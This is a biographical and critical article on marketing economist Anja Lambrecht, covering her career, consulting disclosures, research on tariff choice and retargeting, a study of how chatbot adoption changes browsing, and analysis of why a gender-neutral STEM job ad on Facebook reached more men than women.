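# Anja Lambrecht: career and research of a marketing economist of digital markets

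## Education, career and the advertising markets Lambrecht studies

Anja Lambrecht is a marketing economist and Professor of Marketing at London Business School. She studies how people respond to online prices and advertising, and how automated systems determine who sees which ad. She has done much of this work with Catherine Tucker, a professor of marketing at the MIT Sloan School of Management. In their best-known joint study, *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019), they ran an ad for careers in science and engineering that was open to both men and women, and found that it reached more men. They attributed the gap to the higher price of reaching women, not to any intent to exclude them.

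Because of that explanation, people outside marketing departments also discuss the paper in arguments about discrimination law and the regulation of algorithms. According to Lambrecht's curriculum vitae (2026), the White House cited it in the Economic Report of the President in 2023 and 2024. She has also spoken on algorithmic bias at American Bar Association events and appeared on two panels at the US Federal Trade Commission's 2018 hearings on competition and consumer protection.

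### Training and posts

From 1995 to 2000, Lambrecht took a joint German and French business degree at Goethe University Frankfurt and Université Paris-Dauphine. She then spent three years in the Frankfurt office of the consultancy McKinsey, mostly on marketing and sales projects for software, media, telecommunications and insurance companies. In 2003 she went back to Goethe for a doctorate, which she finished in 2004. Her dissertation was about how people choose a price plan for internet access and why they often choose one that costs more than they need to pay.

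Lambrecht wrote a handbook chapter on internet revenue models with Bernd Skiera in 2000. Their 2006 article *Paying Too Much and Being Happy About It*, on the same subject as her dissertation, won a best-paper award from the German association of business school professors in 2007.

Lambrecht was a visiting scholar at Stanford in 2005 and a visiting assistant professor at UCLA's Anderson School of Management from 2005 to 2007. In 2005 and 2006 she gave 23 talks on a single paper about three-part tariffs, pricing plans that combine a fixed fee, a usage allowance and a charge for each unit beyond the allowance. One of those talks was at London Business School, which she joined as an assistant professor in 2007. She became an associate professor in 2016 and a full professor in 2019. She held visiting fellowships at UCLA in 2024 and at the University of Chicago in 2025. According to her London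 Business School faculty profile, she now chairs the marketing faculty and holds the Sir John Ritblat Chair.

Lambrecht published her first journal article with Tucker in 2011, with the economist Katja Seim also a co-author. It is about customers who start signing up for an online service but stall partway. Tucker co-wrote eight of the 21 articles in the main publication list on Lambrecht's CV. Lambrecht's newer work is more often with others, including former doctoral students such as Prasad Vana and Mimansa Bairathi. One current project is about what people do online after they start using chatbots.

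### Editorial work and prizes

Lambrecht has been an associate editor at five journals, where most of her own papers have appeared. An associate editor handles individual submissions, usually by choosing expert referees, weighing their reports and advising a senior editor whether to publish the paper, request a revision or reject it. She held the role at *Marketing Science* from 2017 to 2024 and at the *Journal of Marketing* in 2019. She has held it at *Management Science* and *Quantitative Marketing and Economics* since 2021, and at the *Journal of Marketing Research* since 2025. She also sat on the committees that chose new editors for the *Journal of Marketing Research* in 2025 and *Quantitative Marketing and Economics* in 2026.

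Two papers, both with Tucker, won her most prominent research prizes. The earlier one, *When Does Retargeting Work?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2013), studies retargeting, the practice of showing ads to people who have already visited the advertiser's website. It examines when it pays to show these people the exact product they looked at. The paper won the Paul E. Green Award, which goes to the *Journal of Marketing Research* article of the past year with the most potential to contribute to the practice of marketing research. Lambrecht dates the award to 2014, but the American Marketing Association's *Paul E. Green/Vithala R. Rao Award* page lists it under 2013, the year of publication.

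The same paper won the 2018 William F. O'Dell Award, which goes to the article published in the same journal five years earlier that has made the most significant long-term contribution. The judges wrote in a statement published by the American Marketing Association (2018) that retargeting firms had been advertising dramatic sales gains before anyone had rigorously tested the claim. They credited the paper with prompting a series of academic studies and with making advertising agencies doubt their own advice to clients. The evidence for the effect on agencies is thin, because the only one the judges named was Havas Media, which had supplied the data.

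The job-ad study won the 2020 TechSIG-Lazaridis Prize from the American Marketing Association's interest group on technology. In 2026 it won the Donald G. Morrison Long-Term Impact Award, according to Compass Lexecon's *Anja Lambrecht Receives INFORMS 2026 Donald G. Morrison Long-Term Impact Award* (2026). INFORMS, the professional body for operations research, gives the award to a marketing paper from its own journals that has had a significant long-run effect on the field. The study was also a finalist in 2025, when the prize went to Raluca Ursu's paper on how rankings influence online shoppers, according to INFORMS's *Award Winners* page. Lambrecht's paper on three-part tariffs was a finalist for the society's long-term impact award in 2016 and 2017 but did not win. These prizes all recognise influence or promise, and the explanation in an influential paper can still be disputed.

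### Public advice and paid consulting

Lambrecht has advised the British government on digital markets and worked for some of the largest companies in them. In 2021 and 2022 she co-chaired a Digital Markets Research Working Group run jointly by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. From January 2023 to January 2026 she was an independent digital expert for the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator.

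The Competition and Markets Authority named nine independent digital experts as advisers for an initial two years and up to 20 days a year (Competition and Markets Authority, *Experts appointed as UK looks to level digital playing field for consumers*, 2023). The regulator was preparing for new powers to set targeted rules for the most powerful digital firms. It wanted advice and analysis on its current digital cases and help preparing the new regime (Competition and Markets Authority, *CMA independent digital experts biographies*, 2023).

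Lambrecht lists paid consulting and expert-witness work for Amazon, Google, Meta, Zoom and AARP, the American organisation for older people. An expert witness gives a specialist opinion in a legal dispute and is normally hired and paid by one of the parties. In May 2026, about three months after her term at the regulator ended, the economic consultancy Compass Lexecon (2026) announced that she had joined as an affiliate.

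Some of these clients run the systems she studies. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, where the job ad ran, and Google runs the search auction that she and Tucker examined in a later study. Google and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, have also funded her research, according to her *Disclosure Statement* (Lambrecht, 2026). In her own *Disclosure Statement*, Tucker reports grants from both, and consulting for Amazon, Facebook and Google among many others.

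Lambrecht held at least some of her private roles while serving at the regulator. Two months into her term, she declared the post in *Disclosure Statement* (Lambrecht, 2023), along with current affiliations with three consultancies, Analysis Group, Cornerstone and Keystone, and past consulting for Google, Meta and Zoom. She gives no dates or fees for her work with the technology companies, so it is unclear whether any of it fell within her three years at the regulator.

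The papers themselves declare less:

- For the retargeting study, Lambrecht and Tucker thank Havas Digital for data and London Business School's Centre for Marketing for money.
- For the job-ad study, the funding they name is a National Science Foundation award.
- For the search study, Lambrecht and Tucker (2024), in *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, state that no company and no external grant paid for the research and that they have no relevant competing interests. They add that both "have consulted widely outside of this research" and link to their disclosure statements. Yet in the acknowledgements they thank the National Science Foundation for financial support, which is hard to square with the line about external grants.

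The disclosures are a reason to check the reasoning closely, which readers can do from the published numbers. The conclusion that lopsided ad delivery can arise without anyone intending it is convenient for an advertising platform, so readers should know who has paid Lambrecht and Tucker for other work. But they based both studies on figures that the platforms supply to any paying advertiser, so the companies did not have to grant special access or approve the results. In both papers, they also ask platforms to give advertisers a way to avoid uneven delivery.

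### How an online ad reaches a person

Three measures recur in this research. An impression is one display of an ad to one user. Reach is the number of different people who saw the ad, so someone who sees it four times adds four impressions but only one to reach. Click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions.

In the job-ad study, Facebook reported results for each combination of country, gender and age band. The average group received about 1,912 impressions, spread over 616 people, and produced three clicks, a click-through rate of about 0.16%. Because clicks are so rare, a system that predicts them needs many displays to gather enough data.

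The choice of ad happens in an automatic auction, which the platform runs while the page is loading:

1. The advertiser has already described the audience it wants and set a maximum bid, the most it will pay for a click. On Facebook the audience might be adults in one country; on Google it might be anyone who types a particular search term.
2. A user opens a page or runs a search, and the platform collects the ads whose targeting fits.
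3. For each ad the platform computes a quality score, an estimate of how well users will respond to it. The main ingredient is the likelihood of a click.
4. The platform combines bids with quality scores, ranks the ads and shows the winner, or several winners on a page of search results.
5. If the user clicks, the advertiser pays. Click or no click, the platform has one more observation for its next estimate.

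A simplified version of the ranking rule in step 4 is

score = *b* × *p*

where *b* is the bid per click and *p* is the predicted probability of a click. The product is the most the platform can expect to earn from showing the ad once. Suppose one advertiser bids $1.00 and the platform expects 0.2% of users to click. Its score is $0.002, or $2.00 per thousand displays. A rival bids only $0.50 but has an expected click rate of 0.5%, which comes to $2.50 per thousand, so the rival wins with half the bid. To take the slot back, the first advertiser would have to bid more than $1.25.

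A favorable prediction also makes clicks cheaper. Under one common pricing rule, the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up, which here is $0.40 a click. If the platform expected 1% of users to click the rival's ad, the price would fall to $0.20. Similarly, Facebook told advertisers that ads with a higher "relevance score", its version of the quality score, cost less to deliver.

Real auctions are more complicated than *b* × *p*. Google's quality score also reflects how closely the ad matches the search and what visitors do on the page it links to, and a low enough score can keep an ad from appearing. Neither company publishes the full calculation, and advertisers do not see their rivals' bids. But the simple rule shows two ways in which identical instructions from one advertiser can produce different results for different groups of people. Other advertisers may bid more for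 one group, or the platform may estimate *p* better for one group than for another.

To find out which of these is at work, outsiders have to take part in the auction. In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign treatments in a real market, such as which of two ads a person sees. Because the groups differ only by chance, a difference in their later behavior is evidence of the ad's effect. The retargeting study uses a field experiment that a travel website ran with a large ad network.

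Lambrecht and Tucker call their job ad study a "field test" because nobody randomised the ad's delivery. They placed the same ad in 191 countries, let the platform distribute it and read the reports. This method shows very well who received the ad. It is weaker on why, because the researchers have to check rival explanations afterwards, one at a time, and they call their evidence on competing bids "suggestive rather than conclusive". They describe their approach in the later search study as experimental. They controlled the ads and search terms in that study but could not randomly assign people to search for particular names, so it is closer to a field test on the question of why groups saw different things.

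## Research on prices, targeted ads and chatbot use

Lambrecht's first research question was whether customers choose the cheapest price plan for the amount they use. Economists who study price plans usually assume that they do. Lambrecht and Skiera (2006) tested this assumption in *Paying too much and being happy about it*, using four analyses of three data sets.

Lambrecht and Skiera found two biases in how customers choose tariffs. Flat-rate bias, the one most studies of tariff choice report, is choosing a fixed fee when paying by usage would have cost less. Pay-per-use bias is paying by usage when a fixed fee would have cost less. Suppose an internet provider offers unlimited access for $30 a month or charges $2 an hour. A customer who buys the unlimited plan and uses 10 hours overpays by $10 because of flat-rate bias. A customer who pays by the hour and uses 20 hours also overpays by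 $10, in this case because of pay-per-use bias.

They traced flat-rate bias to three causes. Some customers want insurance against a month with a high bill. Some enjoy the service less when they know each use adds to the bill, as with a taxi meter. Others expect to use more than they do. Only this last group is making a mistake, so "bias" is a slightly unfair word for the other two, who get something for their extra $10.

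Customers with flat-rate bias were not significantly more likely to leave, so the provider kept profiting from their overpayment. Pay-per-use bias also brought in extra money at first, but it drove customers away. *Managing Your Customer's Tariff Choice*, an article by Lambrecht and Skiera for managers, uses the example of the BahnCard, the German railway's discount card. Two versions take 25% or 50% off standard fares, and a third gives unlimited travel. If rail passengers behave like the customers in the 2006 paper, the railway has little commercial reason to warn someone who buys the unlimited card and rarely travels, but good reason to warn a frequent traveller who keeps paying for single tickets.

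### Plans with an allowance

Many phone and internet plans are three-part tariffs, and the monthly bill follows a simple formula:

bill = *F* + *p* × max(0, *q* − *A*)

Here *F* is the fixed fee, *A* the allowance, *q* the amount used and *p* the price of each unit beyond the allowance. Take a plan with a $20 fee, a 10-gigabyte allowance and a price of $3 per extra gigabyte. A customer who uses 14 gigabytes pays $20 + $3 × 4 = $32, and one who uses 6 gigabytes pays only the $20 fee.

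Now suppose the same person uses 6 gigabytes one month and 14 the next. Average usage equals the allowance, but the average bill is $26, because the provider charges extra for the heavy month and gives no refund for the light one. If the provider also sells 15 gigabytes for $24, this customer would save money by switching to that plan, while someone who uses 10 every month would not. Under a two-part tariff, which charges a fee plus a price for every unit, the average bill would depend only on average usage.

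In *Does Uncertainty Matter?*, Lambrecht, Seim and Skiera (2007) built a model of this choice that also allowed for customers switching to a competitor, and estimated it on individual customers' internet usage. They found that customers' uncertainty about their own usage is a key factor in which plan they choose, and that it leaves them worse off while raising the provider's revenue. In 2012, Lambrecht, Eva Ascarza and Naufel Vilcassim compared how much people use under two-part and three-part tariffs. The allowance itself seems to increase usage, since customers who switched to a plan with "free" units used significantly more than they had before.

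Her later pricing work includes a 2018 paper with Prasad Vana and Marco Bertini on cashback, a delayed discount that companies hope customers will spend. It also includes a 2023 paper with Yiting Deng and Yongdong Liu on apps that come in free and paid versions.

### Working with Tucker

Lambrecht and Tucker's joint papers also started with services and prices. After their 2011 study of customers who stall while signing up online, they published a 2012 paper on pricing when customers expect a hassle, which had the working title "Waiting for the Cable Guy". They then moved to advertising, starting with a 2013 paper on retargeting. A 2018 paper with Caroline Wiertz is about advertising on Twitter to people who pick up trends early, and a 2023 paper with Xu Zhang is about how far television ads shift the timing of purchases at an online travel platform. In between, they took up questions of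 fairness in the job-ad study.

The two typically start from a real campaign, which they either buy themselves or observe through the company running it. When the results look odd, they list the possible explanations and try to eliminate them one by one. The retargeting study is a good example of this method, including the point where they could no longer rely on random assignment and had to use judgement. They have also written handbook chapters on field experiments.

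### The retargeting experiment

When someone looks at a hotel on a travel website, a tiny invisible image on the page lets an ad network record the visit in that person's browsing profile. The network later recognises the browser on another website and shows either a generic ad for the travel company's brand or a "dynamic" ad with the exact product the person viewed. According to one industry blog in 2010, personalised ads were four times as effective as generic retargeted ones.

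Lambrecht and Tucker (2013) used data from a travel company's 21-day field experiment. It covered 77,937 browsing profiles of people who had looked at a specific hotel and then visited other sites in the ad network. The generic ad showed a beach scene and the company's logo. The dynamic ad showed one hotel the person had viewed and three others with a similar location and star rating. Each day, each person was randomly assigned one of the two types. The company paid the network an agreed rate, so no auction could interfere with the assignment. Fewer than 0.01% of displays led to a click, so Lambrecht and Tucker studied purchases instead.

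The generic ad did better. In their simplest model, a person was about 1.1 percentage points less likely to buy on a given day with the dynamic ad than with the generic one, a large gap given how few people buy on any one day. Their main model, which follows the time until purchase, implies that people who saw the dynamic ad bought at about a third of the rate of those who saw the generic ad.

Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation is that shoppers start with a broad goal, such as a relaxing holiday, and only later care about details such as the size of the pool, so a picture of one hotel is too specific at first. To find people in the later stage, they used visits to travel review sites such as Tripadvisor. After such a visit, the dynamic ad trailed the generic ad by 0.3 percentage points in the simple model, down from 1.4. Lambrecht and Tucker describe this as no longer underperforming, which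 slightly overstates the result, because the dynamic ad still trailed in their main model too. It did clearly better only when people had visited a review site and were also browsing travel content that day, in which case it led to purchases at roughly twice the rate of the generic ad.

People chose for themselves whether to visit review sites, though, and those who did were more likely to buy anyway (14.6% bought, against 8.6% of the rest). Lambrecht and Tucker therefore repeated the analysis on visitors alone, before and after their visit, in case visitors were a different kind of shopper. They also excluded purchases within two days of a visit, in case the reviews themselves had persuaded people. The pattern held in both checks.

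They then took the question to an online experiment with 162 participants. Half imagined that they wanted a beach holiday but had no destination in mind. The other half imagined looking for a hotel in Hawaii with a very large pool. Participants rated how likely they were to visit the company's site and book, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Generic ad | Dynamic ad |
|---|---|---|
| Broad idea of a holiday | 5.2 | 4.6 |
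| Specific hotel in mind | 4.2 | 5.6 |

The dynamic ad raised more privacy concerns, but adjusting for these concerns did not change the result. The ratings were of an imaginary trip, so they support the explanation but do not prove that it accounts for the sales data.

I would trust the average result most, but the ads it compares differ in two ways. A dynamic ad is more specific than a beach scene, and it is also busier because it has to fit several products into a standard template. Lambrecht and Tucker therefore present the experiment as a comparison of the two formats as companies commonly use them.

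The experiment also had no group that saw no retargeted ads, so it cannot show whether retargeting is profitable. In the experiment, 10% of people bought something, compared with 2% of everyone who saw any of the company's ads, but this comparison overstates the effect of retargeting because people who have already looked at a hotel are more likely to book one. Better evidence comes from a separate study described by the American Marketing Association, in which retargeted ads caused 14.6% more users to return to a website within four weeks.

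In a later paper, *Personalized Online Advertising Effectiveness*, Bleier and Eisenbeiss (2015) used two large field experiments and two lab experiments and found that personalised banners raise click-through especially early in the purchase process. This is in tension with the advice to start with generic ads. The two findings are compatible if early personalised ads attract curious clicks that do not lead to sales, but neither study establishes whether this happens.

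### What people do after they adopt a chatbot

*The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (2025), which Lambrecht wrote with Padilla, Lam and Brett Hollenbeck, is an observational study of chatbot use. The researchers started with records of 1,179,088 people's desktop browsing in 2022 and 2023, and kept the 74,940 people who were online on at least four days in every month from November 2022 to October 2023. They counted someone as an adopter after three consecutive weeks with at least one visit to a chatbot, and dated adoption to the first of those weeks. That left 2,041 adopters.

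Comparing them with people who never adopted would be misleading. Before adoption, the adopters made about 33 searches a week, against 8 in the larger group of 74,940. The researchers therefore compared people who had just adopted with people who would adopt later:

effect = change among adopters − change among those yet to adopt

If adopters go from 33 searches to 27 while later adopters go from 33 to 34, the estimated effect is −6 − 1 = −7 searches. The method still works if early adopters are heavier users, but it fails if their habits were already changing differently from those of later adopters. To guard against that, the researchers also adjusted for each person's visits to email, shopping and news sites.

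Searches jumped in the first three weeks, probably because people tend to meet the definition of adoption in weeks when they are busy at their computers. There was no clear change from week 3 to week 19. From week 20 on, searches were about 22% below their earlier average. The researchers interpret the delay as a period of learning, and argue that a hidden cause would have to have no effect for five months to produce the same pattern.

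The table gives the main weekly results from week 20 on, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors. Website figures are counts of browser requests, and one page can generate several.

| Weekly measure | Average before adoption | Estimated change | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional searches | 32.7 | −7.1 | −14.0 to −0.2 |
| Requests to the 1,000 biggest sites | 3,220 | +470 | −490 to +1,431 |
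| Requests to all other sites | 1,105 | −488 | −905 to −71 |
| Ads seen | 212 | −154 | −298 to −11 |
| Requests to Stack Overflow | 0.94 | −0.65 | −1.33 to +0.03 |
| Requests to Wikipedia | 13.9 | −1.1 | −12.2 to +10.0 |
| Requests to Reddit | 14.4 | +12.7 | −11.1 to +36.6 |

The declines in searches, traffic to smaller sites and ads are statistically significant, but their sizes are very uncertain. The decline in searches could be close to zero or above 40%. The ad figure covers only three ad-serving domains and leaves out social media. Most of the decline in ads was in display ads (the banners on web pages), and the researchers found no significant decline in search ads.

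Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, lost visits, though the estimate comes from 287 people and is significant only at the 10% level. Padilla and colleagues found no significant effect on Wikipedia or Reddit, and suggest that chatbots were a poorer substitute for reliable facts and personal experience. That is plausible, but the margins of error are so wide that Wikipedia could have lost most of its visits from these users without the study detecting it. The researchers also say that searches for a website's name did not decline, but their estimate is a 30% fall, too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

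Desktop records also leave out phone use, so a search that moves to a phone appears not to have happened. Nearly all the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 worked from fixed training data and gave no links to other sites. Padilla and colleagues expect the losses to persist or grow now that chatbots can look things up and Google puts AI answers above its results, but they cannot test that forecast with their data.

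### A study that points the other way

Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, also used Comscore browsing data, running to 2024, and the same three-week definition of adoption. They followed 4,394 people who adopted between August 2023 and January 2024. After adopting, these people visited a larger number of different websites each week, and the increase lasted throughout the 12 weeks of follow-up. Their searches rose at first and then declined, though these estimates are noisy.

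The two studies' findings on searches conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Padilla and colleagues also find an early jump in searches and no clear drop before week 20, and Gholami and colleagues stop at week 12. The studies also measure different aspects of website use. A person can visit more sites while making fewer requests to small ones, by looking at a page or two on each. Gholami and colleagues also point out that people may start using a chatbot just when they have a complicated task, for which they would visit more sites anyway.

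They add newer evidence from 308 people whose browsing they recorded in detail from May 2025. Among chatbot users, 70% of chatbot queries and 64% of search queries were followed by a visit to an outside site within five minutes. This seems inconsistent with the idea that people get an answer and stop browsing, although it does not show that the chatbot sent them to the site. The most useful next test would be a follow-up of more than 20 weeks with recent chatbots, which neither study provides.

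### Who pays for the content

If smaller sites do lose visitors, they lose ad viewers and potential subscribers. Lambrecht and Kanishka Misra had studied the trade-offs for sites that earn money from both ads and subscriptions in *Fee or Free?* (2017). A fee brings in money from committed readers but turns others away, and the site loses the ad income from their visits.

Chatbots make it harder for a site to choose between a paywall and free access because they can reduce both subscription and ad income. Padilla and colleagues found lower traffic at education sites that depend on subscriptions or sales to institutions, as well as fewer display ads. The drop in ads was concentrated among people who visited shopping sites most, whom advertisers tend to pay more to reach. Adding a paywall would further reduce a site's ad income, but without one the site still has fewer visitors to show ads to.

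In a study with Mimansa Bairathi and Anita Rao, Lambrecht found that song clips on TikTok lead people to listen to more music on Spotify, so short snippets do not always take customers from the original. A clip leaves the listener wanting the rest of the song, but a chatbot's answer may be all the reader wanted.

Padilla and colleagues suggest that publishers should charge AI companies for access to their content, and expect this to work best for material that is valuable and hard to find elsewhere. According to London Business School's *How GenAI is changing the way consumers behave online*, Stack Overflow already licenses its archive of questions and answers, including for training AI, and sells businesses software based on it.

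## Why a gender-neutral job ad reached more men than women

Lambrecht and Tucker's work on fairness took up a question that computer scientists had left open. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014), Datta, Tschantz and Datta built a tool that simulates large numbers of web users. They set 500 of these users to male and 500 to female on Google's ad settings page, sent them all to employment websites, and recorded the ads they then saw on the Times of India site. Ads for a coaching service promising jobs paying more than $200,000 appeared 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the women.

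Two months later the ads had become rare. They appeared only 48 times, always to men, which was too few for a statistical conclusion. Datta and colleagues could see only what a user sees, so they could not tell whether the advertiser, Google or some interaction between them had caused the original gap.

Lambrecht and Tucker studied uneven delivery from the advertiser's side, using the platform's reports of who saw the ad. They posted a draft online in October 2016. *Management Science* accepted the paper in March 2018 and printed it in July 2019. Before publication, Ben Edelman, who discussed the paper at the National Bureau of Economic Research, suggested that they also try the ad on other platforms.

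### One ad in 191 countries

The advertiser was a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The ad showed a picture representing these fields with the words "Information about STEM careers". It ran on Facebook as 191 identical campaigns, one per country, each open to all adults. The website initially bid up to $0.20 per click. Once a campaign had reached more than 5,000 people, the website paused it at the end of that day. If a campaign had not reached that many people after a week, the website raised the bid, to at most $0.60. It did so in 29 countries, most of them wealthy.

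Facebook showed the ad about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, a gap of 28%. The gap was 15% among people aged 18 to 24, 34% at 25 to 34 and 45% at 35 to 44. Women who saw the ad tended to see it more times than men did, so the gap in the number of people reached was wider. The published averages imply that the ad reached roughly 45% more men than women.

### Clicks, users and national inequality

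Women clicked on the ad at a higher rate than men, averaging 0.167% across campaigns compared with 0.131% for men. These rates don't support the explanation that the ad reached more men because they were more interested. A system designed to maximise clicks would have favoured women if it had predicted clicks accurately.

Facebook might instead have been aiming for equal numbers of clicks from each group, which would mean showing the ad to women less often because they are more likely to click. Lambrecht and Tucker reject this because clicks varied a lot between age groups, but they hardly varied between men and women. Men clicked 3,570 times and women 3,507 times, and among people aged 45 to 54 the counts were 413 and 414. There is no evidence that Facebook has such a rule, and it is hard to see why the company would want one, but the differences between age groups do not exclude a rule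 that equalizes clicks between men and women.

Lambrecht and Tucker also give evidence against the explanation that women were harder to find on Facebook. They cite figures that women made up 54% of American users and 59% of active users worldwide. They also found that an American advertiser could reach 33 million women with an interest in science or engineering, compared with 26 million men.

One of their own figures, though, suggests that the ad may have reached more men because Facebook had more male users. Men held 56% of Facebook profiles worldwide, 27% more than women, which almost exactly matches the gap in displays. This may be a coincidence, and the worldwide figure cannot explain why the gap was three times as wide at ages 35 to 44 as at 18 to 24. But the cap on each campaign gave small countries far more weight than their populations would, so the gender balance within each country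 matters more than the world total. They report that balance only for the United States. I consider this the least settled of the explanations they rule out.

Next they considered whether Facebook's system had learned local prejudice, for example from earlier job campaigns in countries where few women have careers. If so, the gap between the numbers of men and women who saw the ad should be smaller in countries where women are closer to equality. They used World Bank data on women's employment, primary and secondary schooling, and legal and institutional equality, and compared countries above the median on each measure with the rest. The gap did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

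This test is weak because they counted countries without data as not above the median. The equality index covered only 42 countries, so the other 149 went into the lower group whatever their real position. When they repeated the analysis in an appendix for displays instead of people, two of the four measures did matter. The gap was narrower in countries with more secondary schooling for women, as the prejudice explanation predicts, but wider in countries where more women work, contrary to that explanation. The results therefore give the prejudice explanation little support but do not rule it out.

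### The price of reaching women

Lambrecht and Tucker favour a different explanation, that other advertisers crowded out the career ad by bidding more to reach women. Their evidence is the bids that Facebook suggested to advertisers in 2016 for each age group and gender in each country. These averaged $0.45 and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men.

A simple auction shows how this could produce the gap. Take the website's bid of $0.20 per click and the average click rates above, and suppose the platform predicts those rates correctly. The career ad is then worth this much to the platform per thousand displays:

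- men: 0.20 × 0.00131 × 1,000 ≈ $0.26
- women: 0.20 × 0.00167 × 1,000 ≈ $0.33

An invented rival, a retailer, has an ad worth $0.24 per thousand displays to men and $0.40 per thousand to women. The career ad wins the displays to men and loses the displays to women, even though women are more likely to click on it. Nobody in this example has any view about who should work in science. The website could win both groups by bidding just over $0.24 per click, but it would first have to know that it was losing the displays to women.

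If crowding out explains the gap, the gap should be widest at the ages where advertisers pay the largest premium to reach women rather than men. The table compares the gap with this premium, using the published counts and estimates.

| Age | Extra displays to men | Extra suggested bid for women |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 15% | 1 cent |
| 25–34 | 34% | 12 cents |
| 35–44 | 45% | 10 cents |
| 45–54 | 37% | 3 cents |
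| 55 and over | 22% | 8 cents |

The price explanation fits the gap in ad reach between men and women well up to age 44 and poorly after that. At ages 45 to 54 the gap is large, although showing ads to women cost hardly any more than showing them to men. The price estimates are imprecise, so this does not refute the explanation, but the age pattern supports it less than the paper's emphasis on younger women suggests.

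Advertisers may pay more to reach women because women buy more. Lambrecht and Tucker cite an estimate that women control $4.3 trillion of the $5.9 trillion that American consumers spend. They also used data from an online retailer of household and fashion goods that had run identical campaigns for men and women. Women who clicked were more likely than men who clicked to add something to their cart, and the difference was largest among younger people. This difference would justify a higher bid for a woman's click, at least for this retailer.

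The career website paid almost exactly the same for each click, $0.12086 for men and $0.12087 for women. If women were more expensive to advertise to, one might expect their clicks to cost more. Lambrecht and Tucker reply that the website had the same maximum bid for everyone and paid only when it won an auction, so the expensive auctions for women that it lost did not affect the average price. This is a good answer, but it means that the prices paid cannot be used as evidence for crowding out.

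The larger problem is that they never saw a rival's bid and never varied their own as an experiment. The website raised its bid in 29 countries, but it chose them because the ad was doing poorly there, so comparing them with the rest is weak evidence of a higher bid's effect. The suggested bids are a reasonable stand-in for competition, but Facebook did not disclose how it calculated them.

### The same ad on other platforms

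Following Edelman's suggestion, Lambrecht and Tucker ran small American campaigns on three more services. Again they let the platforms choose between men and women.

| Platform | Displays to women | Displays to men | Click rate, women | Click rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's display network | 26,817 | 38,000 | 1.71% | 0.97% |
| Instagram | 1,560 | 9,595 | 0.27% | 0.59% |
| Twitter | 52,363 | 66,243 | not reported | not reported |

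Men saw the ad more often on all three platforms, so the pattern is not peculiar to Facebook, but the cause may differ between platforms. The Google results look most like those of the original test, with women clicking far more than men but still seeing fewer ads. On Instagram, men clicked twice as often as women, so a system that followed clicks would also have favoured them. Women's clicks cost more there too ($1.74 against $0.95), so price also favoured showing the ad to men.

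The price explanation fits the Twitter results least well. The campaign spent $31.00 on women and $46.84 on men, or about 59 cents per thousand displays for women and 71 cents for men. As on Facebook, these figures leave out the auctions that the ad lost, so women could still have been the more expensive audience overall, though the Twitter results don't show that they were.

### When the content of the ad decides

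The best evidence for crowding out came from other researchers. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested Lambrecht and Tucker's hypothesis by running one Facebook ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, keeping the content and target audience the same. Men's share of the people shown the ad fell from over 55% at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest. This would be expected if women cost more to reach, since a small budget goes to the cheapest displays. The researchers couldn't see rival bids, but they changed only the budget.

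Ali and colleagues then ran different ads at the same time, with the same budget and neutral targeting, so that the ads faced the same competition. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was over 75% male, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was over 90% female. The pictures in the ads accounted for most of the difference, which appeared from the start, before Facebook could have learned much from users' reactions.

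To find out whether software was sorting the pictures, researchers made some of them 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but the image data was still in the file. The invisible pictures produced nearly the same skew as the visible ones. When the ads targeted all American adults, the audience was about 60% men for stereotypically masculine images and about 45% men for feminine ones, whether or not the images were visible. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's automated analysis of the images must have affected delivery.

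Job ads showed the same effect. Ali and colleagues advertised 11 occupations, with five pictures for each. The audience for lumber jobs was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for janitor jobs was over 65% female and over 75% Black. The higher price of showing ads to women cannot explain these differences, because it would have affected every ad.

The reasoning about the STEM ad therefore overlooks the possibility that Facebook's software wrongly predicted less interest from women, even though they clicked at a higher rate than men. Suppose it treated the science picture as a sign of male interest and predicted a click rate of 0.10% for women. At $0.20 per click, a thousand displays of the ad would then be worth $0.20 for women and $0.26 for men. A rival advertiser offering $0.24 per thousand for everyone would win the displays to women, even with no difference in price between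 women and men.

The click rates may also be misleading, because the women who saw the ad may not have been typical. If the ad won only when Facebook expected a particular woman to be unusually interested, the women's high click rate could be partly a result of the uneven delivery. This could happen under either explanation, since a high price and a low prediction both raise the level of predicted interest needed for the ad to reach a woman.

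Lambrecht and Tucker checked whether the ad appealed more to men. They asked 152 Americans how likely they would be to click on it, and men and women gave almost the same answers. But 19% thought the ad was aimed at men, and only 3% thought it was aimed at women. The survey cannot show how image-reading software would classify the picture, but this difference suggests the software might have associated it with men.

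The two mechanisms compound each other in an auction. Rivals' bids set the price of reaching each group, and the platform's prediction determines how much the advertiser's own bid counts towards that price. Ali and colleagues show that both mechanisms operate on Facebook, but nobody knows how much of the 28% gap each one caused. Running the STEM ad alongside a blank one, with the same budget and audience, would have helped to separate them, because any skew that both ads shared could not come from the science content.

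### Later audits of job ads

Most later researchers have tried to isolate the platform's own choices by removing rival bidding from the comparison. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, advertised pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but have different workforces. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more than half are women. The two ads ran at the same time and faced the same rivals. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's ad than for the Instacart ad, but on LinkedIn the difference was not significant.

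Lambrecht and Tucker left out LinkedIn because it does not report results by gender. The 2021 audit used voter records to target men in some North Carolina counties and women in others, so the location of each display revealed the viewer's gender. Its result for LinkedIn is reassuring about how the platform treats the content of job ads, but it does not measure crowding out. If showing ads to women costs more there, both ads in a pair would reach fewer women, and the comparison would still show no difference.

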